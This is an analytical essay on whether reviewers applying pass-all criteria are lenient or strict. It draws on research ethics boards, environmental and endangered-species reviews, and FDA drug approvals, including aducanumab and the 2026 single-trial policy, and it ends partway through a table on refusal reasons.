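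Three boards reviewed the same study plan. The first, which ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified as Coast IRB, of Colorado, approved it unanimously after asking the company to simplify the consent form to a fifth-grade reading level. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". An employee of the second board called the plan "awful", and that board asked for the results of animal tests that the plan mentioned but that did not exist. The third board wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. One of its members called the plan the riskiest thing he had seen there and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it.

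Coast's mistake was partly about a precise criterion, whether the FDA had cleared the device for sale. The investigators had told the board that it had, and the board took this as evidence that the device needed no further risk assessment. Kutz told Congress that a search of the FDA's online database would have turned up no such clearance. A board that wants to approve a study can accept a convenient claim without checking it, and then it doesn't need to interpret the word "reasonable" loosely.

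All three boards were commercial and two of them stopped the study, so the test does not show that assessors are lenient when the applicant pays them. GAO did not send the plan to any university board, so it is unknown whether one would have done better, and universities also have an interest in winning grants for their own researchers. The test shows that a fee-paid board can fail badly, but it gives no usable estimate of how often that happens, particularly as GAO picked boards that looked easy to apply to.

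Shah and colleagues also found that the odds of a chair counting payment as a benefit were 3.6 times as high at independent boards as at boards affiliated with an institution. This is only a hint, because the sample had just 21 chairs of independent boards and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 11.3. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* notes that researchers know even less about for-profit boards than about other boards. The money involved has grown, and Senator Warren's office (2023) warned that private equity firms' purchases of boards were making conflicts of interest worse.

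The applicant's freedom to choose a board may matter more than the fee, because one lenient board is enough to get a bad study through, however strict the others are. GAO also set up a fictitious board that had a mailbox instead of an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to an ongoing trial of invasive surgery, and five others enquired.

### Demands in place of refusals

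Boards seem to reject few studies, at least when the risk is low. No board rejected the European brain-injury study, but boards in ten of the 18 countries wanted at least one more round of review before the first approval. In the recorded American meetings, boards questioned the consent arrangements or asked for changes to them in 88% of reviews. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* describes a panel that helps researchers prepare their proposals. The panel amended 90% of the proposals it saw from 2013 to 2015, and the ethics board wanted further revisions to 47%.

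Ethics boards can demand changes to a study, which weakens two of the motives for leniency. A member who thinks a consent form is inadequate can say so without ending a colleague's project, and so has little reason to spare the applicant. False fails also matter less, as they did for pupils who could retake an exam. At the same 5% rate of false fails per criterion, a sound study has a 66% chance of meeting eight criteria without an objection, and a 98% chance if the board reconsiders each objection once.

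The same arithmetic explains how an all-must-pass rule can make a board seem overly strict. In this example, one sound study in three would meet at least one mistaken objection. Researchers do most of the work of answering it, so the board has little reason to limit its objections. A longer list makes the process stricter for applicants by adding chances for a mistaken objection, even if assessors apply each item as before.

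According to *The Ethics Police*, researchers tend to accept the case for ethical review but often feel that boards are bureaucratic and dwell on unimportant details. The American Association of University Professors objected in *Research on Human Subjects* (2006) to applying the federal rules to methods that pose no serious risk. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* adds that boards often ask for changes to a study's design, which most people regard as outside the boards' job. The boards have some textual support for this, because the first criterion mentions "sound research design", a phrase vague enough to allow a strict reading as easily as a lenient one.

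Some institutions try to limit this. At Grand Valley State University, the board's *Criteria for Approval* ties every required change to one of the federal criteria and treats other comments as advice. HHS is preparing to rewrite the Common Rule, partly to "reduce administrative burden" on investigators and boards. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, sees the plan as a threat to vulnerable people. HHS had not published the proposed text when she wrote in September.

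If boards can be strict because researchers can revise their proposals, we would expect boards to remain lenient where revision cannot help. Researchers can fix a consent form in an afternoon, but a study whose risks outweigh its benefits may be beyond repair. The boards that Lidz and colleagues recorded pressed hard on consent and often neglected the balance of risk and benefit. However, they also neglected safety monitoring in more than half of the relevant reviews, and researchers can usually add that without abandoning the study. The evidence therefore gives more support to the idea that boards object freely when researchers can revise than to the idea that boards are lenient when revision cannot help.

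A low refusal rate can also leave out studies that a board stopped without formally rejecting them. In the GAO test, the second board asked for so much evidence that the investigators withdrew, because they lacked the expertise to invent convincing answers. A real company with a poor study might also withdraw if it could not supply what a board asked for, and a count of formal rejections could miss it.

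### How much fear of blame explains

But boards also have reason to fear blame for a wrong approval. Relias Media's *Common compliance problems* reported that between October 1998 and June 2002, the HHS office that oversees boards wrote to 155 institutions about compliance and cited all but 13 of them for at least one violation. Of its 1,120 citations, 1,014 concerned the boards. Within weeks of the GAO testimony, Coast IRB announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

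Fear of blame could also explain why boards spend so much time on consent forms. An inspector can find a missing sentence in a form years later, but will find it harder to show that a committee weighed risks badly. *Managing What You Can't Measure* observes that boards often keep minutes to the legal minimum, "presumably for liability reasons". If fear of blame is the cause, it makes boards strict about whatever leaves a written record, which may do little for the subjects' safety. A more innocent explanation is that every member can read a consent form, while only some can judge a surgical technique.

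Research ethics boards face little risk of inspection. GAO reported in 2023 that one HHS agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would take more than 500 years to visit all 2,300 boards, although HHS also inspects boards for cause. A board that fears blame is probably worried mostly about a scandal, a lawsuit, or a repeat of the citations issued in earlier years.

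Fear of blame cannot explain all of the strictness either. The chairs in the telephone survey were classifying hypothetical procedures, so nobody would have held them responsible for a child's death. Most still judged a risk comparable to that of a car trip to be higher than a board may approve. They may have carried over habits of caution from their real work, or they may have been poor judges of small risks. Comparing boards' decisions before and after a federal citation would help to separate these explanations. If fear of blame drives strictness, the cited boards should demand more changes afterwards than similar boards that were not cited.

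## Environmental review and endangered species

A company planning a dam or a pipeline often changes its design before any agency has made a finding, whereas a researcher usually changes a study after the ethics board objects, which leaves a record of the objection. A low number of failed projects could therefore mean either that the assessors were lenient or that the companies had improved their projects.

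Two American laws raise this problem. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a federal agency that expects a project to have "significant" environmental effects must write a long report about them, but can then approve the project anyway. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 is closer to a veto, because it can block a project that jeopardises even one listed species, whatever the project's benefits.

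### Significant effects under NEPA

NEPA covers projects that federal agencies build, fund or permit, and it has three levels of review. Agencies list kinds of action that normally have no significant effect, such as resurfacing a road, and give these a *categorical exclusion* from further study. If a project is not on the list and its effects are uncertain, the agency writes an *environmental assessment*. This leads to either a *finding of no significant impact* or an *environmental impact statement*, which describes the effects in detail and compares alternatives.

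The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, has estimated how many reviews end at each level. GAO reported in 2014 that nobody kept a complete government-wide count, but that some agencies had their own figures for 2008 to 2012.

| Reviews | Categorical exclusion | Environmental assessment | Full statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies (the Council's estimate) | about 95% | under 5% | under 1% |
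| Department of Energy | 95% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Forest Service | 78% | 20% | 2% |

Most federal decisions are small, so the rarity of full statements does not prove leniency. But agencies have a strong reason to avoid full statements. The Council found that those finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. "Significant" is also a vague criterion. For most of the years from 1978 to 2025, federal regulations required agencies to weigh a project's setting and the intensity of its effects, including effects on public health and on nearby parks or wetlands, but set no measurable threshold at which an effect became significant.

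An agency can also avoid the full statement by changing the project. Suppose a planned road would drain a marsh. If the agency moves the road, adds culverts and bans construction during the nesting season, it may conclude that the remaining harm is insignificant. This conclusion is called a *mitigated finding of no significant impact*. Courts have accepted such findings since the 1980s, and in 2011 the Council advised agencies to rely only on measures they had the authority and money to carry out.

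People disagree about whether these findings are a success or an evasion. Supporters say developers build better roads to avoid a four-year study, which was the purpose of the law. Critics say the agency has called the same harm insignificant because of promises that nobody will check, and has left the public a shorter document to object to. Each view can be right about some projects. Inspecting the marsh five years later would help show which is right there, but NEPA does not generally require agencies to do such inspections.

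In 2023 Congress wrote the three levels of review into the statute and set deadlines of two years for a full statement and one year for an assessment. In 2025 the Council withdrew its government-wide regulations and the main departments issued their own procedures, so agencies no longer share a detailed definition of significance.

The Supreme Court also made it harder to challenge an agency's review. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had faulted the full environmental impact statement, of more than 3,600 pages, for not adequately examining the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed in May 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, courts must defer to agencies' decisions under NEPA, and the law focuses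 on the proposed action itself. Even when an agency has broken the law, a court need not always suspend the approval while the agency repairs its analysis.

A Cato Institute review of the case argues that some lower courts had turned a purely procedural law into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects. If so, lawsuits had given NEPA something like the veto that Congress had left out of it. The Supreme Court's opinion also blamed earlier rulings for making cautious agencies write ever longer statements, a form of strictness driven by fear of blame. With less to fear from the courts, agencies will probably now find fewer effects significant. This will be hard to confirm by comparing reviews from 2024 and 2026, because the definitions and the administration changed around the same time as the case law.

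### Section 7 and the Tellico Dam

Under section 7, a federal agency whose project may affect a listed species must consult one of two expert services. The Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) handles most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) handles marine species and fish such as salmon. Most consultations are informal and end when the service agrees that the project is unlikely to do harm.

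If harm is likely, the service writes a *biological opinion* on whether the project would *jeopardise* the species, which means appreciably reducing its chance of survival, or would destroy or "adversely modify" its designated critical habitat. If the project would do either, the service looks for "reasonable and prudent alternatives" that avoid the problem. The project can go ahead if it adopts one, but it generally has to stop if there are none.

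Each species and each habitat is a separate criterion, so a project cannot make up for jeopardising a whale by helping salmon. Brandon (2015) notes that a jeopardy finding can halt a major federal action regardless of cost or social impact, although many scholars consider section 7 a surprising failure. The word "appreciably" gives the services some discretion over when to find jeopardy.

The most famous case left little room for interpretation. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist found a small fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood, and the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) listed it as endangered in 1975. The dam would have destroyed the fish's only known habitat. TVA argued that the Endangered Species Act should not apply to a nearly finished dam that Congress was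 still funding. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act did apply, although the government had already spent more than $100 million on the dam.

Congress responded that year by creating the Endangered Species Committee, often called the God Squad, which can exempt a project from section 7. It consists of six senior federal officials and one member from each affected state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must normally find, before granting an exemption, that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative and that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action.

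The new committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico in January 1979, because the dam's benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it. Congress then used a clause in a spending bill to order TVA to complete it anyway. TVA had tried and failed to narrow the scope of the law, and a lenient reading of "jeopardise" could not have saved the dam, which went ahead only because Congress granted a waiver.

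The finding was less certain than it looked. The darter survived in rivers where biologists had moved it and in other populations they found later, and FWS took it off the list in 2022. In 2025 a team of biologists argued that it had never been a separate species.

### The 2026 exemption

The committee granted only two exemptions before 2026. The first, in 1979, was for a dam in Wyoming. The second, in 1992, was for logging in northern spotted owl habitat in Oregon, and covered 13 of the 44 timber sales the government had asked it to exempt. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least quarterly, but it granted no exemptions that year.

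On March 31, 2026, the Endangered Species Committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said environmentalists' lawsuits threatened energy supplies during the war with Iran. A separate clause of the Endangered Species Act, which had never been used before, requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. The vote was unanimous and the meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, gas industry secures Endangered Species Act exemption in Gulf of Mexico*.

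Section 7 had not stopped the drilling. In a 2025 opinion, NMFS had found that drilling without precautions could jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain. Oil companies had kept producing while following the service's alternative, which included measures to prevent ships from striking whales. Under the committee's usual test, that alternative would have ruled out an exemption. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones through 2029. Farah (2026) reported in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* that a federal judge in June dismissed a challenge to the 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it moot.

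With only three exemptions in 47 years, biologists had little reason to expect that someone else would let a project proceed after they had failed it. The alternatives probably matter more, because they let NMFS record that drilling might drive a whale species extinct without shutting down the Gulf's oil industry, much as an ethics board can fault a consent form without ending the study.

### How often the services find jeopardy

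*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (Malcom and Li, 2015) examined all 88,290 consultations that FWS recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. FWS found jeopardy in two. No finding of jeopardy or adverse modification stopped or extensively altered a project. Clark (2016), who then headed Defenders of Wildlife, the conservation group where Malcom and Li also worked, presented this result alongside earlier counts. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) is a similar study of NMFS.

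| Period | Service | Consultations | Jeopardy findings | Projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1981 | FWS | 10,762 | 173 (1.6%) | 2 |
| 1987–1991 | FWS | 73,560 | 350 (0.5%) | 18 |
| 2008–2015 | FWS | 88,290 | 2 (0.002%) | 0 |
| 2000–2017 | NMFS | 24,893 | 72 (0.3%) | 0 |

Most of these consultations were informal and concerned projects unlikely to do much harm. Nossaman, a law firm, reports 81,461 informal and 6,829 formal consultations for 2008–2015. But the fall in jeopardy findings is just as striking among formal consultations alone. GAO's *Endangered Species Act* (1992) found that the two services together reported no jeopardy in about 90% of their biological opinions from 1987 to 1991. In 2008–2015, FWS found no jeopardy in 99.97% of formal consultations.

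Malcom and Li wanted to show that the act does not severely restrict the economy. A published reply, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, accepts their counts but denies that the counts show anything about economic costs. A project can go ahead after a jeopardy finding and still incur heavy costs because of it. High Country News gives the example of the Delta smelt, a small California fish whose protection sometimes means less irrigation water for farmers.

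The low count is also awkward for conservationists. Li told Mongabay in *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (2015) that the count raised significant questions about why FWS had "virtually ceased" finding threats to species' survival. Clark suggested that agencies might have become better at planning projects, that FWS might lack the staff to look closely, or that, to avoid conflict, it might be discouraging its biologists from finding jeopardy. She thought more than one of these could be true.

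Lack of staff may partly explain why FWS so rarely finds jeopardy. NMFS, which handles far fewer consultations, finds jeopardy in about 1.5% of its formal consultations, a much higher rate than FWS. *Same law, diverging practice* (Evansen, Li and Malcom, 2020) compared more than 120 consultations with the services' own handbook and found that NMFS followed it more closely. However, NMFS also protects smaller populations of salmon and other species separately, and a single project can more easily jeopardise a small population than a whole species.

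### Small harms

The counts do not show how the services reason about individual projects. Owen (2012), in *Critical Habitat And The Challenge Of Regulating Small Harms*, collected 4,048 opinions on fish from 2005 to 2009, counting each species in a document separately, and read 138 of them closely. He also interviewed biologists at both services.

In 44 of the 138 opinions, the service expected the project to leave the habitat worse off overall. In more than 80% of those 44, it expected the damage to help cause "take", the act's term for killing or otherwise harming protected animals. Yet it did not find jeopardy or adverse modification in any of the 44. It usually reasoned that the project affected only a small part of the habitat. In one opinion, it allowed work at a gravel pit partly because the work would affect less than 1% of a river within the watershed.

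The act has no exemption for small harms, so the services had in effect read one into "adverse modification". Some of their own staff disagreed. In slides that Owen presented at the Environmental Law Institute, an NMFS biologist wrote that even "a relatively small but permanent loss" of critical habitat should count. The services' reading can be reasonable for one gravel pit but still fail to protect the river from many projects. If each project degrades 1% of the remaining good habitat, 69 projects degrade half of the original good habitat without any of them failing review. In some opinions, the services admitted that small changes were steadily degrading the habitat, then cleared the project a few paragraphs later.

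Courts have rejected some of these readings. Owen found only 26 decisions on adverse modification in the act's history, and the challengers had won 19. Challengers presumably chose the services' weak opinions, so the services would lose far less often if someone challenged every opinion. Still, the rulings suggest that some opinions went beyond lenient reading and broke the rule.

The same opinions contain good evidence that the services improve projects. In about 96% of them, the services imposed measures to reduce the harm, such as replanting shade trees, making it easier for fish to pass a road crossing, or having a biologist watch the work. In 45% of the opinions, the service expected the habitat to end up better than before, partly because many of the projects were restoration work. Senatore (2013), in *A Comment on "Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms"*, cautions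 that most consultations are informal and never produce such an opinion.

### Leniency or early compliance?

Owen says the count is low mainly because the agency proposing a project and the service reviewing it have many chances to revise the project before a finding, and they usually take them. One biologist told him that the services sometimes send an agency a draft opinion finding jeopardy, and that the agency usually responds by changing the project. The final opinion then records no jeopardy, even though the criterion led to the change. Owen leaves open which side concedes more in these negotiations.

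Clear standards can prompt these changes even earlier. For some protected salmon, NMFS issued a rule with quantitative standards for fishing plans, so managers knew in advance what would pass. Evans and colleagues reported fewer jeopardy findings than expected for fishing's effects on coho salmon and steelhead, and attribute this to the advance planning. The clear standards make this low failure rate easier to trust.

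Early compliance is a weaker explanation for the fall from 350 jeopardy findings to two. Agencies were already negotiating in the 1980s, and nearly all the projects that failed review in that decade went ahead after changes. For early compliance to explain the fall, agencies would have had to become extraordinarily good at anticipating objections. Owen also found that neither service made any finding of jeopardy or adverse modification for a fish from President Obama's inauguration on January 20, 2009, to the end of that year. Projects could hardly have improved so suddenly, although less than one year of data could be a fluke.

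The Delta smelt case gives a more direct reason to suspect leniency. Bork, Moyle and colleagues describe an opinion in which FWS said that the fish was probably "in the midst of demographic collapse" but still approved water projects likely to increase its risk of extinction. FWS may have reasoned that any one project could do little further harm to a species already close to extinction, which is a defensible but perverse reading of "appreciably reduce".

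One FWS office, in Utah, found jeopardy far more often than the others. Across all offices, FWS found jeopardy in 7.2% of Owen's opinions, but without the Utah office the figure is 2.4%, so that office must have found jeopardy in about a fifth of its opinions. This may be because of an arrangement on the upper Colorado River, where FWS has treated water withdrawals as a threat to four native fish but accepts a joint recovery programme as the remedy. If so, biologists in Utah found jeopardy freely because a remedy was already available, which would fit the idea that other offices are lenient because they are reluctant to stop projects.

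Assessors sometimes err on the strict side. Houck (1982), in *The "Institutionalization of Caution" Under § 7 of the Endangered Species Act*, asked what the services should do when they don't know the answer. When NMFS reviewed lobster fishing in 2021, it gave endangered right whales the benefit of the doubt by relying on worst-case assumptions. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that it could not do this, because the act requires agencies to judge what is likely to happen. Fear of blame may have contributed to NMFS's approach, since a right whale tangled in fishing gear is conspicuous, but NMFS also believed the law required it to favour the species.

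Agencies with a stake in a project sometimes miss serious harms. In 22 consultations, NMFS found jeopardy where the agency proposing the project had judged that harm was unlikely or that there would be none. Evans and colleagues say that agencies underestimated the harm in 71% of disagreements, but their table of individual species findings shows the reverse, with about 11,100 overestimates and 3,500 underestimates. Only the serious cases are therefore safe to rely on, and even those could reflect a lack of biological expertise as much as motivated reasoning.

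Consultations cover different numbers of species, which allows a rough test of whether a longer list makes assessors more lenient. The 72 NMFS consultations that found jeopardy contained 641 jeopardy findings, or about nine each, while the average formal consultation covered three or four species or populations. If longer lists made assessors more lenient, the consultations that found jeopardy would tend to cover fewer species than average. But projects that affect many species, such as approving a pesticide for use across a region, also tend to do more damage. And once a service has found jeopardy for one salmon population, finding it for eight more adds little to the penalty.

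### Data that would separate the two

The method that exposed the Regents teachers would not work here. A cluster of exam scores at 65 was evidence against the teachers who marked them, because pupils could not aim for an exact score. Developers can choose how much wetland to drain, so if many projects fall just under a half-acre limit, the developers may have made their car parks smaller.

To tell compliance from leniency, researchers would need the first and final versions of both the agency's proposal and the biologists' opinion. If the first draft of the opinion found jeopardy and the final version did not, a smaller dam or a guaranteed flow of water would suggest compliance, while an unchanged dam would suggest leniency, unless new evidence had come in. Some developers make changes before they submit anything, so comparing drafts would undercount compliance.

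Newly listed species could help test whether early compliance keeps the number of jeopardy findings low. A developer who designed a project before FWS listed a species had no reason to design around it, as TVA had none in 1967. If FWS found jeopardy no more often in its first opinions on such projects than in opinions on projects designed after the listing, early compliance could explain little of the low count. Outside biologists could also judge the final plans without knowing the official verdict, as teachers from other schools did with New York's exams.

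The most direct evidence that the services are lenient would be populations falling further after a finding of no jeopardy than the opinion predicted. GAO's *Endangered Species Act* (2009) reported that FWS had incomplete information about how consultations affected listed species, and Evans and colleagues could not find enough data to judge whether NMFS's findings had been right.

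## Drug approval

Drug regulators have better evidence than biologists, who seldom learn whether a finding of no jeopardy was right. A company has to test its drug on patients before it applies for approval, so outsiders can compare the regulator's decision with the results. American drug law is also a clear example of an all-must-pass rule.

### Seven grounds for refusal

Section 355(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lists seven grounds for refusing a new drug. If any one of them applies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse the application, after offering the company a hearing.

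| Ground for refusal | Vague or sharp? |
|---|---|
| The company did not test safety adequately | Vague: it must use all methods "reasonably applicable" |
| The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe | Vague: "safe" has no measure |
| Manufacturing cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity | Sharper: "inadequate" is an open word, but laboratories can measure strength and purity |
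| The FDA has too little information to judge safety | Vague |
| There is no "substantial evidence" that the drug works as its label claims | Vague |
| Patent information is missing | Sharp |
| The label is false or misleading | Mixed: a false statement is easier to establish than a misleading one |

Nearly every drug has side effects, so the FDA judges safety against benefit. A drug that makes patients' hair fall out can be safe enough for treating cancer but not for treating hay fever. As in ethics review, a large benefit can make up for a risk but not for a failure on another criterion, such as a contaminated factory.

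The fifth ground has caused the most argument. The statute defines *substantial evidence* as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2008) is somewhat more precise, requiring a study to separate the drug's effect from the placebo effect, biased observation and spontaneous changes in the disease. But the regulation allows several kinds of comparison group, and the FDA can waive the regulation's requirements for a particular study.

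The FDA does stop drugs on this ground, even though it is vague. OpenJurist's *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* describes one case, in which the agency found the application for the drug Cothyrobal deficient for lack of substantial evidence.

### From two trials to one

Before 1962, companies had to show only that a new drug was safe. The FDA approved Lutrexin on that basis in 1952, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972). Congress added the effectiveness requirement in October 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad. The new law used the plural "investigations," which the FDA generally took to mean at least two convincing trials.

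In November 1997 Congress added a sentence that lets the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs. The older definition remains alongside it, in the same wording a court quoted in 1970 in *Pfizer Inc v. L Richardson* (OpenJurist).

The FDA had been reading the plural flexibly before Congress clearly allowed it, so the amendment partly confirmed existing practice. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) examined the *pivotal trials*, the main trials behind each decision, for drugs approved in three periods. About a fifth of the uses approved from 1995 to 1997 had only one pivotal trial, although the amendment did not pass until the last weeks of that period.

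| | 1995–1997 | 2005–2007 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved uses with two or more pivotal trials | 81% | 60% | 53% |
| Approved uses supported only by trials with no comparison group | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| New drugs that went through a special programme | 35% | 58% | 64% |
| Median patients per trial | 277 | 404 | 467 |
| Median length of trial | 11 weeks | 16 weeks | 24 weeks |

The first two rows, which cover only approvals with complete records, suggest a large fall in the evidence the FDA wanted, but the mix of drugs also changed. Cancer drugs rose from 11% of approved uses to 27%, and drugs for rare diseases from 13% to 38%. The special programmes are for serious diseases that lack good treatments, and some explicitly accept weaker evidence. Among drugs that used none of these programmes, companies randomised patients in 96% of pivotal trials in the first period and 98% in the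 last. Trials also became larger and longer.

The FDA may therefore have kept much the same standard for ordinary drugs while reviewing more drugs of the kinds for which it had always accepted less evidence. The figures don't show whether it also became less strict about which drugs it let into the programmes.

Approval based on a single trial later became the norm. Schneider (2023), in *More than half of novel drug approvals were based on single studies*, reported that 65% of the new drugs approved in 2022 relied on one study. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of supporting studies since 2017.

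In September 2025, the FDA launched a programme for rare diseases with a known genetic cause. *FDA launches program for rare diseases targeting ‘significant’ unmet need* (Eglovitch, 2025) described it as offering companies clearer guidance on what counts as substantial evidence. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default for new drugs in general. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the law stayed the same.

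### What dropping a trial changes

Prasad and Makary set out the main statistical argument for requiring two trials before rejecting it. A drug that does nothing has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of a favourable result in one trial, but about a 6 in 10,000 chance of favourable results in two. Requiring a second trial also blocks some drugs that work. If each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a drug that works passes both trials 81% of the time.

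Suppose 100 drugs reach this stage and half of them work. If the FDA demands two successful trials, it approves about 40 of the good drugs and almost never a useless one. If it demands only one, it approves 45 good drugs and, on average, slightly more than one useless drug. Whether requiring one trial is better depends on how many useless drugs reach this stage. Prasad and Makary argue that companies now understand the biology well enough to test few inert substances, and that a second trial does not help if both trials have the same flaw, such as comparing the new drug with a treatment doctors no longer use.

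The FDA has cut the number of tests while leaving the penalty for failing about the same, which resembles the experiment missing from the evidence on schools and juries. If long lists make assessors lenient, FDA reviewers should now judge the one remaining trial more strictly. Prasad and Makary also predict stricter review, but because reviewers will have more time to examine the trial.

It is too early to check the policy's effect. Many drugs already needed only one trial, so any effect should appear mainly in drugs for common diseases, where the trade journal AJMC expects it to be largest. The FDA can still ask for a second trial, and analysts quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official* called the agency's use of that discretion a "key unknown".

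The FDA's single-trial policy may not last long enough to study. Two officials announced it in a medical journal, and former FDA leaders criticised how they developed and announced it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). By December Makary was no longer commissioner, and the agency was about to change its acting commissioner again (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*).

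### Approvals after a missed endpoint

A trial's *primary endpoint* is the main outcome its designers choose in advance for judging the drug, such as deaths within a year. Johnston, Ross and Ramachandran examined the 210 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2018 to 2021. For 21 of them (10%), a pivotal trial had missed at least one primary endpoint (HealthDay, 2023).

A 10% rate is not by itself evidence that the FDA was lenient, because a missed endpoint is not one of the seven grounds for refusal. The law requires the evidence as a whole to be good enough, and a drug with two clear successes and one miss may well meet that standard. Drugs that work also miss endpoints by chance. If effective drugs have a 90% chance of success in each trial, 19% of those tested in two trials will miss an endpoint in at least one.

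Some of the 21 approvals are harder to defend. According to HCPLive, Johnston and colleagues wrote that other evidence supported some of the drugs but was "less clear" for others. USA Today's *1 in 10 new drugs don't achieve their main goals* (2023) noted that the FDA had given 13 of the 21 an expedited review. That is 62%, close to the 64% of all new drugs that went through a special programme in 2015–2017, so expedited drugs do not seem heavily over-represented. To measure leniency, researchers would also need to know how many drugs missed an endpoint and did not win approval.

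### Aducanumab and "reasonably likely"

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019 for *futility*, because an interim analysis suggested they had little chance of success. Biogen then analysed the fuller data and found that patients on the high dose had declined about 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but that the high dose had not helped in the other.

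In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it could reasonably treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, through a different route called *accelerated approval*, which began in 1992. This route lets the agency rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as a blood count or a brain scan that stands in for a benefit patients would notice. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains. The law requires the surrogate to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For aducanumab, the surrogate was the reduction in amyloid, which had been only an exploratory measure in the trials, according to *US FDA approval of drugs not meeting pivotal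 trial primary outcomes* (Wonder, 2023).

Brain scans showed that the drug reduced amyloid, by 71% on the high dose in the favourable trial and by 59% in the other. Whether this was "reasonably likely" to help patients was harder to judge, because the phrase could mean a 70% chance or a 30% chance and the statute gives no figure. The statute does require the FDA to consider how severe the disease is and whether other treatments exist, so an assessor who reads the phrase generously for a fatal disease with no good treatment is partly doing what Congress asked.

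There were good reasons to doubt that the surrogate met even a generous standard. Several earlier drugs that targeted amyloid had failed to help patients. Amyloid fell substantially in both of aducanumab's trials, but patients did better in only one. Supporters replied that fewer patients in the unsuccessful trial had received the full dose for long enough.

Supporters of aducanumab's approval later gained some evidence from lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid. It slowed decline by 27% in a trial that met its primary endpoint, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. This result makes amyloid clearance more credible as a surrogate for clinical benefit, but it does not establish that aducanumab worked or that the FDA had enough evidence in 2021.

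How the FDA reached its decision is better evidence of leniency. A congressional investigation reported in December 2022 that the agency had spent nine months considering the drug for ordinary approval, then switched to the accelerated route and approved it about three weeks later. The advisers had never voted on whether amyloid was a suitable surrogate. An agency that turns to a vaguer criterion just as a drug is failing the usual one probably wants the drug to pass.

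Reluctance to refuse the drug could explain this, because no new Alzheimer's drug had reached the American market since 2003. Motivated reasoning is another possible explanation, as the investigation also criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen. The number of criteria explains little, because the dispute was always about one criterion.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was stricter. It has its own vague test, whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary", and it refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials, USA Today reported. In 2024 Biogen abandoned the drug and ended the confirmatory trial early.

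Many other surrogate-based approvals lack strong confirmation. RAPS reported on a study of approvals whose pivotal trials had used surrogate endpoints. Only 2% of these approvals were followed by a published randomised, double-blind trial in which the drug improved a clinical outcome.

### The refusal letters

When the FDA turns down a drug, it usually sends a *complete response letter* that lists the problems. The company can fix them and apply again, so a failure often means a delay and perhaps the cost of another trial. The FDA kept most of these letters confidential until July 2025, when it published about 200 of them. In September 2025 it released 89 more and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them.

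The FDA's refusal letters can help show whether sharp criteria stop more drugs than vague ones. Many in the first batch concern manufacturing, including factories that had failed inspections. But that batch covered only drugs that the FDA later approved. Because a company can repair a factory but not a drug that does not work, the batch left out the refusals in which effectiveness mattered most.

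*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* used the FDA's internal files on 151 new drugs that failed on their first application between 2000 and 2012.

| Problem the FDA found | 71 drugs approved later | 80 drugs not approved | All 151 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 39% | 76% | 59% |
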